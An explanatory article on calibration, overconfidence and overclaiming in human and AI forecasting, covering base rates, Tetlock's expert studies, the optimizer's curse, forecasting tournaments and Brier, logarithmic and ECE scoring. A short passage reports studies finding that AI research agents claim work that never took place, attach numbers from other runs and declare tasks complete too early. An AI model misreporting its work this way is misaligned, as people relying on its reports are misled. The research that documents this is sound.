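# Calibration and Overclaiming in AI Forecasting and Strategic Advice

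## What do calibration, epistemic humility and overclaiming mean?

Calibration is how closely a forecaster's stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If a calibrated forecaster gives each of a hundred events a 70% chance, about seventy will happen. Overclaiming is asserting more than the evidence supports, whether in a probability, the scope of a conclusion or an account of work done. Much of the vocabulary comes from meteorologists checking weather forecasts and psychologists studying human judgement. It now also applies to AI, because people ask language models (the systems behind chatbots) what will happen and what to do about it, and they need to know how far to trust the answers.

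### A forecasting question

Wang, Wang and Deng (2026), in *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows*, asked AI systems to forecast, as of 1 July 2026, whether the first official estimate of UK economic growth for April to June would exceed 0.6%. The deadline was 13 August, when the Office for National Statistics (ONS) was due to publish the figure. The question's rules named that release as the source for resolution, the point at which the outcome is known and the forecast can be scored. The quarter had ended by 1 July, so the uncertainty was about a number that nobody had yet published.

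The rule has to name the release because the ONS revises its figures. In the ONS growth table published in May 2026, the first estimate for January to March 2025 is 0.7% and the latest is 0.6%, so the same question about that quarter would resolve Yes on the first estimate and No on the latest.

A forecaster usually starts from the base rate, which is how often events of a given kind happen. Only one of the nine first estimates in the ONS table, from early 2024 to early 2026, exceeded 0.6%, a base rate of 11%. In a longer series, DBnomics' *Gross Domestic Product*, growth exceeded 0.6% in 9 of the 33 quarters from the start of 2010 to early 2018 (27%), and in more than four in ten quarters since 1955. The comparison is loose because those figures are revised, but the base rate clearly depends on which past cases the forecaster counts. Recent quarters look more relevant here, though nine is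 a small sample. The forecaster then adjusts the base rate up or down based on evidence about this particular quarter.

ONS's *GDP first quarterly estimate, UK* (2026) put the figure at 0.4% on 13 August, and the question resolved No. ONS's *GDP quarterly national accounts, UK* (2026) raised it to 0.5% in September, which would not have changed the answer. Someone who had said 10% and someone who had said 40% both correctly favoured No, and it would take many questions, not just this one, to show which of them was better calibrated.

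### Three forecasters, ten events

Suppose Ann, Ben and Cara each forecast the same ten events, and five of the ten happen.

| Forecaster | Forecast for events 1–5 (four happened) | Forecast for events 6–10 (one happened) |
|---|---|---|
| Ann | 50% | 50% |
| Ben | 80% | 20% |
| Cara | 95% | 5% |

Ann gives every event the base rate of 50%. She is calibrated, because half of those events happened. Ben is also calibrated, because 80% of the events he put at 80% happened, as did 20% of the events he put at 20%. Cara is overconfident, because she states more certainty than her record justifies. Events she put at 95% happened 80% of the time, and events she put at 5% happened 20% of the time.

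Discrimination is the ability to give higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that do not. Ann has none, and Ben and Cara have the same amount because they sort the events into the same two groups. Sharpness is how far forecasts are from the base rate, towards 0 or 1. Ann's forecasts equal the base rate, Ben's are 30 points from it and Cara's are 45. Measuring sharpness requires only the forecasts, while measuring calibration also requires the outcomes.

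Ann's forecasts are calibrated but useless for deciding which events to prepare for. Suppose each event costs an unprepared company £100, and a £40 precaution prevents the loss. Ann gives every event a 50% chance, so the company buys all ten precautions and spends £400. With Ben's forecasts, it buys five precautions for £200 and loses £100 when one of the other five events happens, so it pays £300 in total.

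Cara's forecasts also lead to a bill of £300, so at that price her overconfidence is harmless. If the precaution costs £10 instead, Ann's and Ben's forecasts both justify buying all ten, for £100. Cara's 5% implies an expected loss of only £5 per event, so the company skips five precautions. One of those five events happens, and the bill comes to £150, which is £50 more than with the forecasts of Ann, who knows nothing about the individual events.

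A single accuracy score can hide this. The Brier score averages the squared gap between forecast and outcome, so lower is better. Ben gets 0.16, Cara 0.18 and Ann 0.25, which puts Cara well ahead of Ann. Wang and colleagues report calibration separately for this reason. Two of the systems they tested were within a point of each other on a 100-point accuracy scale, but one had nearly twice the calibration error of the other.

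*Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness* (Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery, 2007) simulated Ann's case. An ideal forecaster knew the current state of a simulated atmosphere, while a "climatological" forecaster ignored it and issued the same long-run distribution every time. Over 10,000 rounds, both passed a standard calibration check, even though the climatological distribution had twice the variance of the ideal forecaster's. The paper proposed that forecasters should aim to make their forecasts as sharp as they can while staying calibrated.

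Ten events are too few to judge Cara's calibration reliably. A perfectly calibrated forecaster who gave only 95% and 5% forecasts would still get two or more surprises in ten events about 9% of the time.

### Three kinds of overconfidence

Cara is too certain, which is only one of the things psychologists have meant by overconfidence. Moore and Healy (2008), in *The Trouble With Overconfidence*, found the word in use for three different errors:

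- Overestimation is thinking one's own performance better than it was. A student believes she got five of ten quiz questions right when she got three.
- Overplacement is thinking oneself better than others without justification. She believes her score was the best in the class when half the class beat her.
- Overprecision is excess certainty that one's beliefs are accurate. Asked for a range that they are 90% sure contains the length of the Nile, people give ranges so narrow that, over many such questions, fewer than half contain the right answer.

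These errors can move in opposite directions. On hard tasks, people tend to overestimate their own performance but believe they did worse than others; on easy tasks, both errors reverse. In one experiment that Moore and Healy cite, students facing a quiz on the native plants of the Amazon put their chance of beating a fellow student at 6% on average. Moore and Healy argue that people know their own performance imperfectly and other people's even less well, so they shift their guesses towards what they expected beforehand, especially their guesses about others. Suppose a student expects to score five on a quiz, but it is so easy that everybody scores nine. She might guess eight for herself and seven for the others, underestimating her score while overplacing herself. If everybody instead scores one, she might guess two for herself and three for the others.

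Overprecision is the most persistent form of overconfidence. Changing how researchers put the question makes it larger or smaller, but the changes that Moore and Healy reviewed did not turn it into underprecision. It is also easy to confuse with overestimation. Someone who is too sure that absinthe is a liqueur and not a precious stone overestimates both her performance on that item and the precision of her knowledge. A test that asks a language model for an answer and a confidence level has the same problem. One way to separate the two is to also ask for an expected score over a whole set of questions.

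Researchers have begun to apply all three ideas to AI. *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?* (2025) tests for overplacement. It has a model answer questions and rate its confidence in the role of a random person, an expert or a layman, then compares those ratings with the model's confidence as itself. Moore has since given people and language models the same task, guessing how others answered a survey, in a design that yields all three measures, according to the Social Science Prediction Platform's *Overconfidence in people and Large Language Models*.

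### Four forms of overclaiming

Overclaiming includes more than overconfidence, because an adviser makes many statements without giving a probability. *RIGOURATE* (2026), a study of exaggeration in scientific papers, describes overstated claims as rarely outright false but stronger or broader than their evidence. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) separates a claim into its hypothesis, its strength, the boundary within which it applies, and its status (possible, supported, demonstrated and so on). For example, if an AI system proposes a mechanism for a disease, "the system proposed a mechanism that a laboratory could test" is a weak claim, "the mechanism has support in these cell lines" is a moderate one, and "this is a general principle of the disease" is a strong one. All three concern the same hypothesis but need very different evidence.

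Four forms matter for an AI adviser. Each of these sentences might appear in a briefing on the growth question:

- A probability too extreme: "There is a 97% chance that growth will exceed 0.6%", where the evidence supports something like 15%.
- A conclusion too broad: "British households have stopped spending", on the strength of restaurant bookings in London.
- A contribution called more important than it is: "This is the first method to predict growth from card payments", when a published paper had already done it.
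- Work reported as done that was not: "I tested this method on the last ten years of releases", when no test took place.

A calibration score can reveal only the extreme probability. An adviser whose percentages are perfectly calibrated could still mislead in the other ways, and checking for those requires comparing the text with the underlying evidence. *ScientistCrew* (2026) tests automated checkers on a paper with planted errors, including a result from one dataset presented as holding for two and a comparison with other methods that was never run. *Do AI Scientists Know What's New?* (2026) tests novelty checks by presenting disguised copies of published work as new proposals.

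An AI agent can report its work falsely without inventing anything. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) traced the numbers in papers written by AI research agents and found 53 that were unsupported. Of these, 47 existed in the agent's files but belonged to a different experiment, run or measure. Studies also use the word "overclaiming" differently. *K-Bench* (2026), which grades AI agents on real scientific requests, labels fabricated results and premature completion separately, so its "overclaiming" label is narrower than the term as used here.

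### Why humility is not constant hedging

Epistemic humility means matching the strength of one's claims to the evidence. On 1 July, that meant giving a probability well short of certainty. On 14 August, with the ONS figure published, it meant saying without qualification that the first estimate had not exceeded 0.6%. An adviser that still wrote that growth "may or may not have exceeded" the threshold would have been withholding a conclusion the evidence supported.

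Constant hedging has the same defect as Ann's forecasts, because a "may" in every sentence does not tell the reader which sentences are shaky. It can also be miscalibrated. If Ben had softened his 80% and 20% to 60% and 40%, he would have sorted the events just as well but been underconfident. Nel (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*, says that overconfidence leads people to trust wrong answers and underconfidence leads them to ignore right ones. For claims without numbers, humility usually calls for a specific edit. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* gives the example of reducing a claim about causes to a claim about prediction, which the evidence supports and the author can then make without hedging.

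### Language models and forecasting agents

A language model is a program that assigns a probability to each word, or fragment of a word, that could come next in a text. It writes by picking one, adding it to the text and repeating the process. Developers first train the model on an enormous body of text, adjusting its internal numbers so that it gives a higher probability to the word that came next. They usually then train it on some example answers. After that they use reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers, receives a numerical reward for each, and becomes more likely to produce answers like those that scored well. The reward may come from human ratings, from a second model that predicts those ratings, or from an automatic check, such as whether the answer to a math problem is correct.

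Next-word prediction involves probabilities about text. The probability that "Yes" follows the growth question differs from the probability that growth will exceed 0.6%. A model's training text also ends at a cutoff date, so on its own the model has no access to later news.

A forecasting agent is a language model plus software that lets it do research before it answers. The agent built for *Forecast-Dojo* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) can search dated news, read whole articles and run code, for example to work out a base rate. It forecasts the same event on several successive dates, and one version keeps a notebook of its current beliefs between dates. Two runs on the same question can find different evidence and reach different probabilities, so developers often run an agent several times and average the results. *Forecast-Dojo* uses a backtest, a test on past questions in which the forecaster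 may use only information available before the outcome. The growth question also comes from a backtest.

Such tests often use superforecasters and prediction markets as human benchmarks. Superforecasters are people selected for their exceptional records in forecasting tournaments, and Nel cites them as evidence that people can learn calibration. In prediction markets, traders buy contracts that pay out if an event happens. A contract that pays £1 and trades at 30p implies a probability of roughly 30%.

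## Why do forecasters and strategic advisers overclaim?

Before he identified superforecasters, the psychologist Philip Tetlock measured how well ordinary experts forecast. In the 1980s, he noticed that eminent analysts disagreed fundamentally about how the cold war was going and what would happen next (Harford, 2026, *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*). He asked a widening circle of experts for predictions he could check, then waited to see which came true.

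### Tetlock's political experts

*Expert Political Judgment*, in You On AI Encyclopedia, reports that Tetlock's study ran for almost 20 years and collected 28,000 predictions from 284 experts. Collins explains in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment* that each question offered three outcomes. For example, economic growth might be below 1.75%, between 1.75% and 3.25%, or above 3.25%. The expert divided ten points among the three outcomes. Tetlock scored calibration and discrimination separately.

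The experts were overconfident. When they were 90% sure of something, it happened about 70% of the time, Tetlock said in Knowledge at Wharton's *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'*. On yes-or-no questions, a forecaster who says 90% and is right 70% of the time gets a Brier score of 0.25, the same as a forecaster who always says 50%.

Overall, the experts barely beat a baseline that gave each outcome a one-in-three chance. They beat a group of Berkeley undergraduates but lost to the simple rule of predicting that the recent past would continue. Knowing a subject well raised experts' confidence more than their accuracy.

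The economist Bryan Caplan objects that Tetlock's comparison with the chimp was unfair to the experts. Tetlock asked hard questions and offered only plausible answers, so experts got no credit for ruling out absurd ones, such as GDP growing by a million per cent. Collins accepts the objection but adds that the extrapolation rule is a better baseline, and the experts failed to match that too. The objection matters less for the 90% result, which compares experts' accuracy with their own stated certainty, although people tend to be more overconfident on hard questions.

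Better experts differed from worse ones in how they thought. Tetlock called people who explain events through one big idea hedgehogs, and people who combine many smaller ideas foxes. Foxes had better calibration and better discrimination. He also found that experts of both kinds nearly always worked out their odds as if their own view of the world were correct. Suppose an expert's theory makes a coup 90% likely, a rival theory makes it 30% likely, and she is two-thirds sure of her own. She should say 70%. If she forgets that her theory might be wrong, she will say 90%, and over many such forecasts she will be overconfident, as Tetlock's experts were.

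### Late feedback and vague predictions

Forecasters may overclaim partly because many of them get little feedback. Weather forecasters, who find out the next day whether it rained, are unusually well calibrated. Political analysts may wait years to learn whether they were right, and often nobody checks. Project Hindsight's *Metaforecasting* quotes Tetlock and his co-author Dan Gardner: "Often forecasts are made and then … nothing." *How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19 pandemic?* names the frequency and kind of feedback as an influence on overconfidence. The comparison with weather forecasters is only suggestive, because they also have good physical models and many similar days to learn from.

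Forecasters also learn less than they could from the feedback they get. Many of Tetlock's experts remembered giving higher probabilities to what happened than they had, which left them little to learn from. Tetlock also calculated how far a surprising result should have moved their beliefs under Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in light of evidence. Foxes moved 59% of the required distance and hedgehogs 19%. If Bayes' rule required a drop from 80% to 50%, the typical fox would have gone to about 62% and the typical hedgehog to about 74%. In some exercises, hedgehogs moved in the wrong direction.

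Vague wording makes it even easier to avoid learning. "The government faces a serious risk of losing power in the coming period" is compatible with every outcome, which is one reason some agencies have adopted standard vocabularies that tie words like "likely" to numerical ranges. Tetlock's questions ruled out such vagueness, but the experts found other defences. They said that the event had almost happened, that they had made the right mistake by erring on the safe side, or that the trend would show itself in the longer run. Almost none of them applied the near-miss excuse to rivals whose predictions had failed. When Tetlock adjusted the scores to allow for several of these defences, the hedgehogs still did worse.

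Vagueness protects overconfident forecasters from correction, but it cannot fully explain their overconfidence, because these experts were overconfident on questions with precise answers. They may have carried over habits from careers in which nobody scored their forecasts.

### Clients who reward confidence

Tetlock imagines a television producer choosing between two experts on Saudi Arabia. One confidently tells a story about a coming fundamentalist coup. The other describes sources of instability and forces for stability, and concludes that the status quo will probably continue. The producer chooses the first expert. According to Tetlock, the pundits the media favour are on average considerably worse forecasters than those who say "on the one hand, on the other hand".

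This pattern could arise because experts learn that exaggeration is rewarded, or because experts already differ in confidence and the media pick the most confident. Tetlock's observation fits both explanations. Either way, an audience that hears only the experts the media pick will hear more overclaiming than is typical of the profession.

Rewards at the moment of forecasting do not fully explain overclaiming. Tetlock's experts answered a survey with no serious stakes and no public audience, and they still said 90% when they should have said 70%. Some defenders of hedgehogs, the experts who rely on one big idea, argue that the real aim of a public forecast is influence or reputation, and that only confident forecasters succeed at this. If so, a client who wants accurate probabilities has to pay for accuracy explicitly.

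### Base rates and plans with many steps

When people predict what will happen to a government or an economy, they tend to think more about the forces at work in that case than about how often governments fall. Tetlock says that people expect too much change in the short term (and too little in the long term), which would explain why the crude rule "more of the same" beat his experts.

Strategic plans invite a related mistake. Suppose a company wants to enter a foreign market. It needs a licence, a local supplier, a manager, a product adapted on time and a first large customer. Each step is 80% likely to succeed, independently of the others, and the plan needs all five:

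0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.33

The plan will probably fail, even though each step seems likely to a reader. For the whole plan to have an 80% chance of succeeding, each step would need to be about 96% likely.

The multiplication can also make a plan look less likely to succeed than it is. If all five steps depended on one thing, such as one ministry's goodwill, they might succeed or fail together, and the plan's chance could be as high as 80%. A company that loses one supplier may also find another. An opponent of the plan could make it look hopeless by splitting it into twenty steps and ignoring any chance of recovering from setbacks.

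Tetlock tested a common remedy for overconfidence, thinking through scenarios in detail. Around the time of a Quebec independence referendum, he asked experts whether Canada would break up. Their probabilities for the simple question correctly added up to 1. He then split the outcomes into detailed scenarios involving elections, referendum results and economic downturns. The probabilities now added up to 1.58 on average, and to 2.09 among foxes, because each scenario seemed plausible once it was spelled out. When the experts scaled their numbers back to add up to 1, the foxes did not return to their original probabilities, and their accuracy fell to the hedgehogs' level. A scenario workshop may therefore leave a strategy team with worse probabilities, even if it has other benefits.

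### The optimizer's curse

An unbiased adviser can overclaim simply by recommending the option that looks best. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*.

Suppose an adviser compares ten projects, each of which would really earn £5 million. She estimates each one separately, with errors that average zero and have a standard deviation of £1 million, so about two-thirds of her estimates fall within £1 million of the truth. She recommends the project with the highest estimate. She has very likely overestimated it, since the chance that all ten estimates fall below the truth is only 1 in 1,024. The largest of ten such errors averages 1.54 standard deviations, so on average she tells the client to expect about £6.54 million from a project that will earn £5 million.

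The problem gets worse with more options. Smith and Winkler's example, quoted in the online entry *Optimizer's curse*, has three equally good options and an average overstatement of 0.85. With a hundred options it would be about 2.5. The effect shrinks when the options differ in value, because the option that looks best is then more often the best one. *Correction to: "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) fixed an error in the simulated figures but found that this pattern held.

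The same arithmetic applies when a client picks among advisers. If ten consultants each estimate what their own plan will deliver and the client hires the one with the highest estimate, the client has probably hired the one with the largest error, even if none of them exaggerated. It is hard to say how much of the disappointment in real projects comes from this effect, since it depends on how large the errors are and how much the options differ.

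### Shrinking estimates towards a reference class

Smith and Winkler's remedy, which they call "disciplined skepticism", is to adjust each estimate towards what one would have expected before making it. That expectation can come from a reference class, a set of similar cases whose results the adviser already has. Reference-class forecasting starts from those results, much as a forecaster starts from a base rate.

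Suppose records of comparable finished projects show average earnings of £5 million. The adjusted estimate is:

adjusted estimate = class average + w × (raw estimate − class average)

where w = V / (V + E)

V is the variance (the squared standard deviation) of true values across the class, and E is the variance of the adviser's errors. The weight w is therefore the share of the variation in her estimates that reflects real differences between projects. In the example of ten equally good projects, V is zero, so w is zero and every estimate is adjusted to £5 million, the true value.

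If the projects' true earnings differ with a standard deviation of £1 million, the same as the errors, the weight is one half. The highest of ten raw estimates will average about £7.18 million, but the project behind it will earn an average of about £6.09 million. Halving the estimate's distance from £5 million gives £6.09 million, which removes the disappointment on average.

The adviser's raw estimates were unbiased, meaning that her errors averaged zero for projects of a given value, but that did not make them calibrated. Calibration requires that the projects she put at £7 million, for example, turn out to be worth £7 million on average. Shrinking her estimates achieves this, provided that the class and the error sizes are right.

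Shrinking the estimates can also change which option ranks first. Suppose project A has a raw estimate of £8 million with an error of £2 million, and project B has £7 million with an error of £0.5 million. With the same reference class, A's estimate shrinks more because it is more speculative, falling to £5.6 million while B's falls to £6.6 million.

Choosing the reference class is the hard part because different sets of past cases give different base rates, as with the question about UK growth, and an adviser who favours a plan can look for a set that makes it look good. When no outside record exists, an analyst can estimate the average and spread from the options themselves. Smith and Winkler's paper and a similar one published a year later both use this hierarchical analysis, according to the blog post *The optimizer's curse* (2026). There is less evidence that people benefit from comparing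 cases systematically. *A survey of human judgement and quantitative forecasting methods* cites a study in which experts' accuracy in predicting decisions in eight conflicts rose from 32% to 46% when they rated how similar past cases were to the current one.

### What forecasting tournaments changed

If poor feedback, vague questions and the wrong rewards cause overconfidence, changing them should reduce it. From 2011 to 2015 IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, ran a tournament that changed all three. Five university teams competed for the best Brier score on hundreds of questions about political, economic and military events, most of which resolved within about a year. One question was whether Turkey would release the Kurdish leader Abdullah Öcalan before 1 April 2013. Thousands of people made more than a million forecasts, according to *Mathematically aggregating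 experts’ predictions of possible futures*.

The Good Judgment Project, which Tetlock co-led, won each year. *Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting* (Mellers, McCoy and colleagues, 2023) describes what it did. The project used short online training to teach volunteers to consider several reference classes, average different sources and watch for overconfidence. Trained forecasters were 6% to 11% more accurate than untrained ones each year. The project also randomly assigned people to work alone or in online teams of roughly 10 to 15, and the teams did better in all four years. It called the most accurate 2% superforecasters and put them into elite teams.

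Those are gains in accuracy, which could come from better discrimination as well as better calibration. On calibration, *How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19 pandemic?* describes the project's members as exceptionally good, and reports that the project credited its choices about incentives, team composition and training. It is less clear how much each of these contributed to calibration. Selection has some basis, since a researcher from the project writes in *Scientific American* that accuracy was partly skill and that a record of about twenty questions was enough to be useful. Twenty questions can help to rank forecasters, but they are far too few to check whether the events someone gives a 90% chance happen about 90% of the time.

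The designers expected training to work by reducing biases such as overconfidence, but they found that more than half of the improvement from training, teamwork and selection came from reducing noise, or random scatter in the forecasts. Noise can itself look like overconfidence. Some of the events that a noisy forecaster puts at 90% deserve that figure, but others deserve 70% and random error pushed their forecasts up. As a group, these events happen less than 90% of the time, even if the forecaster has no general tendency to exaggerate.

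The tournament also showed a systematic error in the opposite direction, with averages of many people's forecasts being too cautious. Suppose an event starts at even odds and three people each have a different, independent piece of evidence that would justify a forecast of 70%. Their average is 70%, but someone with all three pieces should say about 93%. Mellers and colleagues therefore pushed averages away from 50%, turning 70% into as much as 90%. This helped most with large crowds working independently. It helped less with teams, whose members shared what they knew, and superforecaster teams did not need it.

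### A million collective forecasts

Prediction markets and forecasting platforms share many of the tournaments' conditions: precise questions, visible results, and money or reputation at stake. In a study published in PNAS in October 2026, Michael Gilead's group at Tel Aviv University examined about a million resolved questions from Polymarket, Kalshi, Manifold and Metaculus, with horizons from hours to years. According to the abstract, as quoted in *Prediction Markets Are Accurate* (Tabarrok, 2026), events given a probability of p% happened about p% of the time.

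NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские ученые попробовали ответить на вопрос* (2026), an Israeli news report in Russian, adds that calibration was already good after the first quarter of a contract's life, when most of the information had yet to come in, and that accuracy then improved, mainly through better discrimination. But the platforms gave probabilities that were too high for events involving military conflict, international relations and technology, and too low for those involving elections.

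Forecasts can be well calibrated overall despite such errors because the errors partly cancel. Suppose a forecaster gives a 30% chance to each of 100 conflict questions and 100 election questions, and 20 of the conflict questions and 40 of the election questions come true. The pooled forecasts are perfectly calibrated, but the conflict forecasts overestimated the danger by half. The preprint, *The knowability of the future*, concluded that the future may be "statistically knowable earlier and more broadly than often assumed". Its authors corrected this small overclaim in the published abstract, which drops the phrase and mentions the biases in "highly consequential areas".

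A market can be calibrated without being the best source available. *Prediction Markets Underperform Simple Baselines For Infectious Disease Forecasting* (Dudley and Magdaleno, 2026) found that simple baselines forecast infectious disease better than markets did. Still, the PNAS result is strong evidence that overconfidence is not a fixed feature of human forecasting. It concerns collective forecasts, though, so we can infer little from it about a single adviser hired to write a strategy.

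### Forecasts of AI progress

Recent forecasts about AI have mostly underestimated progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of progress with what various groups had predicted. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated it most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it.

Todd includes his own forecasts, which were more optimistic than most. In 2025 he predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. AI reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the companies passed $100 billion in July. In a December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve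 an open mathematics problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one of them in September 2026, although formal validation could take several years.

Company leaders were the main group to overestimate the speed of AI progress, though only slightly. Todd estimates that what they promised in six months tended to arrive in six to 18 months. Most forecasters correctly predicted that AI would not yet have large effects on GDP or employment.

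These misses are less independent than they look, because faster progress in the same models drove most of them. They also do not show that forecasters were too humble, since a forecaster can expect slow progress and be too sure of it. A low central estimate allows for a surprise only if the range around it is wide. Todd gave AI a 7% chance of solving a Millennium problem by the end of 2027, so he was 93% sure that it would not. In three of the five formal forecasts he scores, the outcome fell within his stated range. The other two missed because progress was much faster than he had allowed for.

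His explanation for the errors is a problem for anyone who recommends shrinking estimates. In early 2025 it was unclear whether a recent acceleration would continue or fade, so he often put his forecast halfway between the faster trend and the older one. A careful forecaster using a reference class would do the same, but it made his forecasts too slow because the older years were no longer a good guide.

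### When caution is the bigger error

A single adviser is likely to overclaim if they have never checked their past forecasts against outcomes, were chosen partly for sounding sure, and are recommending the most attractive of many plans. Overclaiming is also likely when an adviser forecasts dramatic change in something that usually stays the same, such as a government or a border. In those cases, a client can reasonably lower the estimate without knowing anything about the adviser's character.

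Forecasts are more likely to be too cautious when someone averages the views of people who know different things, or when a process is growing quickly and the forecaster relies on the years before it took off. The people who receive forecasts can make the same mistake. Penn Gazette's *Getting It Righter* reports that on 17 March 2020, forecasts from Good Judgment Inc., the company that Tetlock and Mellers founded, implied about 2.5 million Covid deaths worldwide by the end of March 2021. The eventual count was 2.8 million. At the time, people asked the company's forecasters whether such numbers were of any use, and one forecaster says the government would have prepared for something much bigger had it believed the forecasts.

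Lowering every forecast would have made that forecast worse, so corrections should be based on the forecaster's record where there is one. Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) does this for political experts, showing their median forecasts next to versions corrected for pessimism.

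## How is calibration measured?

The Brier and logarithmic scores compare each forecast with its outcome and reflect both calibration and discrimination. Expected calibration error (ECE) measures only calibration. It groups forecasts with similar probabilities and compares each group's average forecast with how often the events happened.

### The Brier and logarithmic scores

For yes-or-no questions, let the outcome be 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not.

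Brier score = average of (forecast − outcome)²

logarithmic score = average of ln(probability given to what happened)

The Brier score is based on the squared distance between the forecast and the outcome. Lower scores are better, and one large miss raises the score more than several small ones. The logarithmic score is higher when the forecast gave a high probability to what happened. It is never above zero, scores closer to zero are better, and the penalty grows without limit as that probability approaches zero.

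Suppose a forecaster gives each of ten events a 90% chance, and seven happen. Each of the seven adds (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 and each of the other three adds 0.9² = 0.81:

(7 × 0.01 + 3 × 0.81) / 10 = 0.25

If she had said 70%, she would have scored 0.21. The difference of 0.04 is the square of her calibration error, (0.9 − 0.7)². The table adds two other forecasts for the same ten events.

| Forecast for every event | Brier score | Logarithmic score |
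|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | −0.69 |
| 70% | 0.21 | −0.61 |
| 90% | 0.25 | −0.76 |
| 99% | 0.29 | −1.39 |

Her 90% ties with 50% on the Brier score but does worse on the logarithmic score.

The two scores differ most when an event happens that a forecaster considered nearly impossible. If she gave the event a 1% chance, her Brier penalty is 0.98. If she had said 0.1%, the penalty would be 0.998, almost the same, but her logarithmic score would fall from −4.6 to −6.9. Metaculus prefers logarithmic scores because it wants to forecast rare events with large consequences. But a single 0% forecast for an event that happens gives a score of minus infinity, however good the rest of the record is, so Metaculus accepts only probabilities between 0.1% and 99.9% on yes-or-no questions.

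### Why the Brier score is proper

Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a scoring rule proper if a forecaster gets her best expected score by reporting what she believes. The rule is strictly proper if any other report gives her a worse expected score.

Some natural-looking rules fail this test. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* gives the example of predicting whether a fair die will land on six, with a score equal to the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. A forecaster who honestly says 17% earns 0.72 on average, but she would average 0.80 by saying 5% and even more by saying 0%.

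The Brier score removes this temptation. Suppose she believes that the probability is p and reports q. She expects a penalty of (1 − q)² with probability p, and q² with probability 1 − p:

expected Brier score = p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²

= q² − 2pq + p

= (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

Her report does not affect p(1 − p). The other term, (q − p)², is zero when q = p and positive otherwise. Any report except her true belief therefore makes her expected score worse, which is what makes the Brier score strictly proper. Her score of 0.25 on the ten events splits the same way, with the observed frequency of 0.7 in place of p. The squared term is 0.04 and p(1 − p) is 0.21.

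The logarithmic score is also strictly proper. Its expected value, p ln q + (1 − p) ln(1 − q), is highest when p/q = (1 − p)/(1 − q), which is true only when q = p.

Two proper scores can rank the same forecasters differently. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) compared several versions of one language model, and the version with the best Brier score did not have the best logarithmic score.

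### Murphy's decomposition

A mediocre Brier score could come from poor calibration, poor discrimination or hard questions. In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy showed how to separate them. His method puts all forecasts of the same probability into a group and compares each group with its outcomes:

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

- Reliability is the average squared gap between a group's forecast and how often its events happened. It measures miscalibration, so despite the name, lower is better.
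- Resolution is the average squared gap between how often a group's events happened and the overall base rate. It measures discrimination, so higher is better. It has nothing to do with a question resolving.
- Uncertainty is the base rate times one minus the base rate. It depends only on the events.

The averages give larger groups more weight. For Ann, Ben and Cara, the three forecasters who each judged the same ten events, the terms are:

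| Forecaster | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Ben | 0 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| Cara | 0.0225 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.1825 |

Cara does worse than Ben only because of her calibration, and Ann's score is simply the uncertainty.

Brier scores from different sets of questions are not directly comparable, because the uncertainty term depends on the questions. If 10% of events happen, a forecaster who always says 10% scores 0.09. This is better than Ben's 0.16, even though her forecasts don't distinguish one event from another. Analysts often adjust for this with a skill score, which is one minus the ratio of the forecaster's score to the score of a reference forecast, such as always giving the base rate. Ben's skill score would be 1 − 0.16/0.25 = 0.36. *Interpreting the skill score form of forecast performance metrics* (2019)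 argues that such ratios are biased and lose useful information, so it helps to report the original scores as well.

Murphy's method also needs several forecasts of each probability. *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026) points out that the decomposition becomes trivial if every forecast is a different number. Each group then has one event, which either happened or did not, so reliability equals the whole Brier score and resolution equals uncertainty. Analysts usually avoid this by grouping similar forecasts into bins, such as 60% to 70%. Merkle and Hartman (2018), in *Weighted Brier score decompositions for topically heterogenous forecasting tournaments*, add that the method suits repeated forecasts of one kind of event, such as rain, better than tournaments that mix topics and time horizons.

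### Reliability diagrams, ECE and AUROC

For each bin of forecasts, a reliability diagram plots how often the events happened against the average forecast. A calibrated forecaster's points lie near the diagonal. Cara shows the usual pattern of overconfidence. Her point for 95% forecasts is below the diagonal, because 80% of those events happened, and her point for 5% forecasts is above it, because 20% happened. If a forecaster's probabilities are consistently too high, all of her points lie below the diagonal.

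ECE turns the diagram into a single number:

ECE = sum over bins of (share of forecasts in the bin) × |average forecast − observed frequency|

For the ten events forecast at 90%, ECE is 0.20. Cara's ECE is 0.15, and Ann and Ben both have a perfect score of 0. ECE measures only how closely forecasts match observed frequencies.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures only ranking. It is the chance that a forecaster gave a higher probability to a randomly chosen event that happened than to a randomly chosen event that didn't, with ties counting as half. Five of Ben's events happened and five didn't, which gives 25 pairs to compare. He ranked 16 correctly, tied 8 and got 1 wrong, so his AUROC is (16 + 8/2)/25 = 0.80. Cara's is also 0.80, and it wouldn't change if she halved all her forecasts. Ann's is 0.50, the same as guessing.

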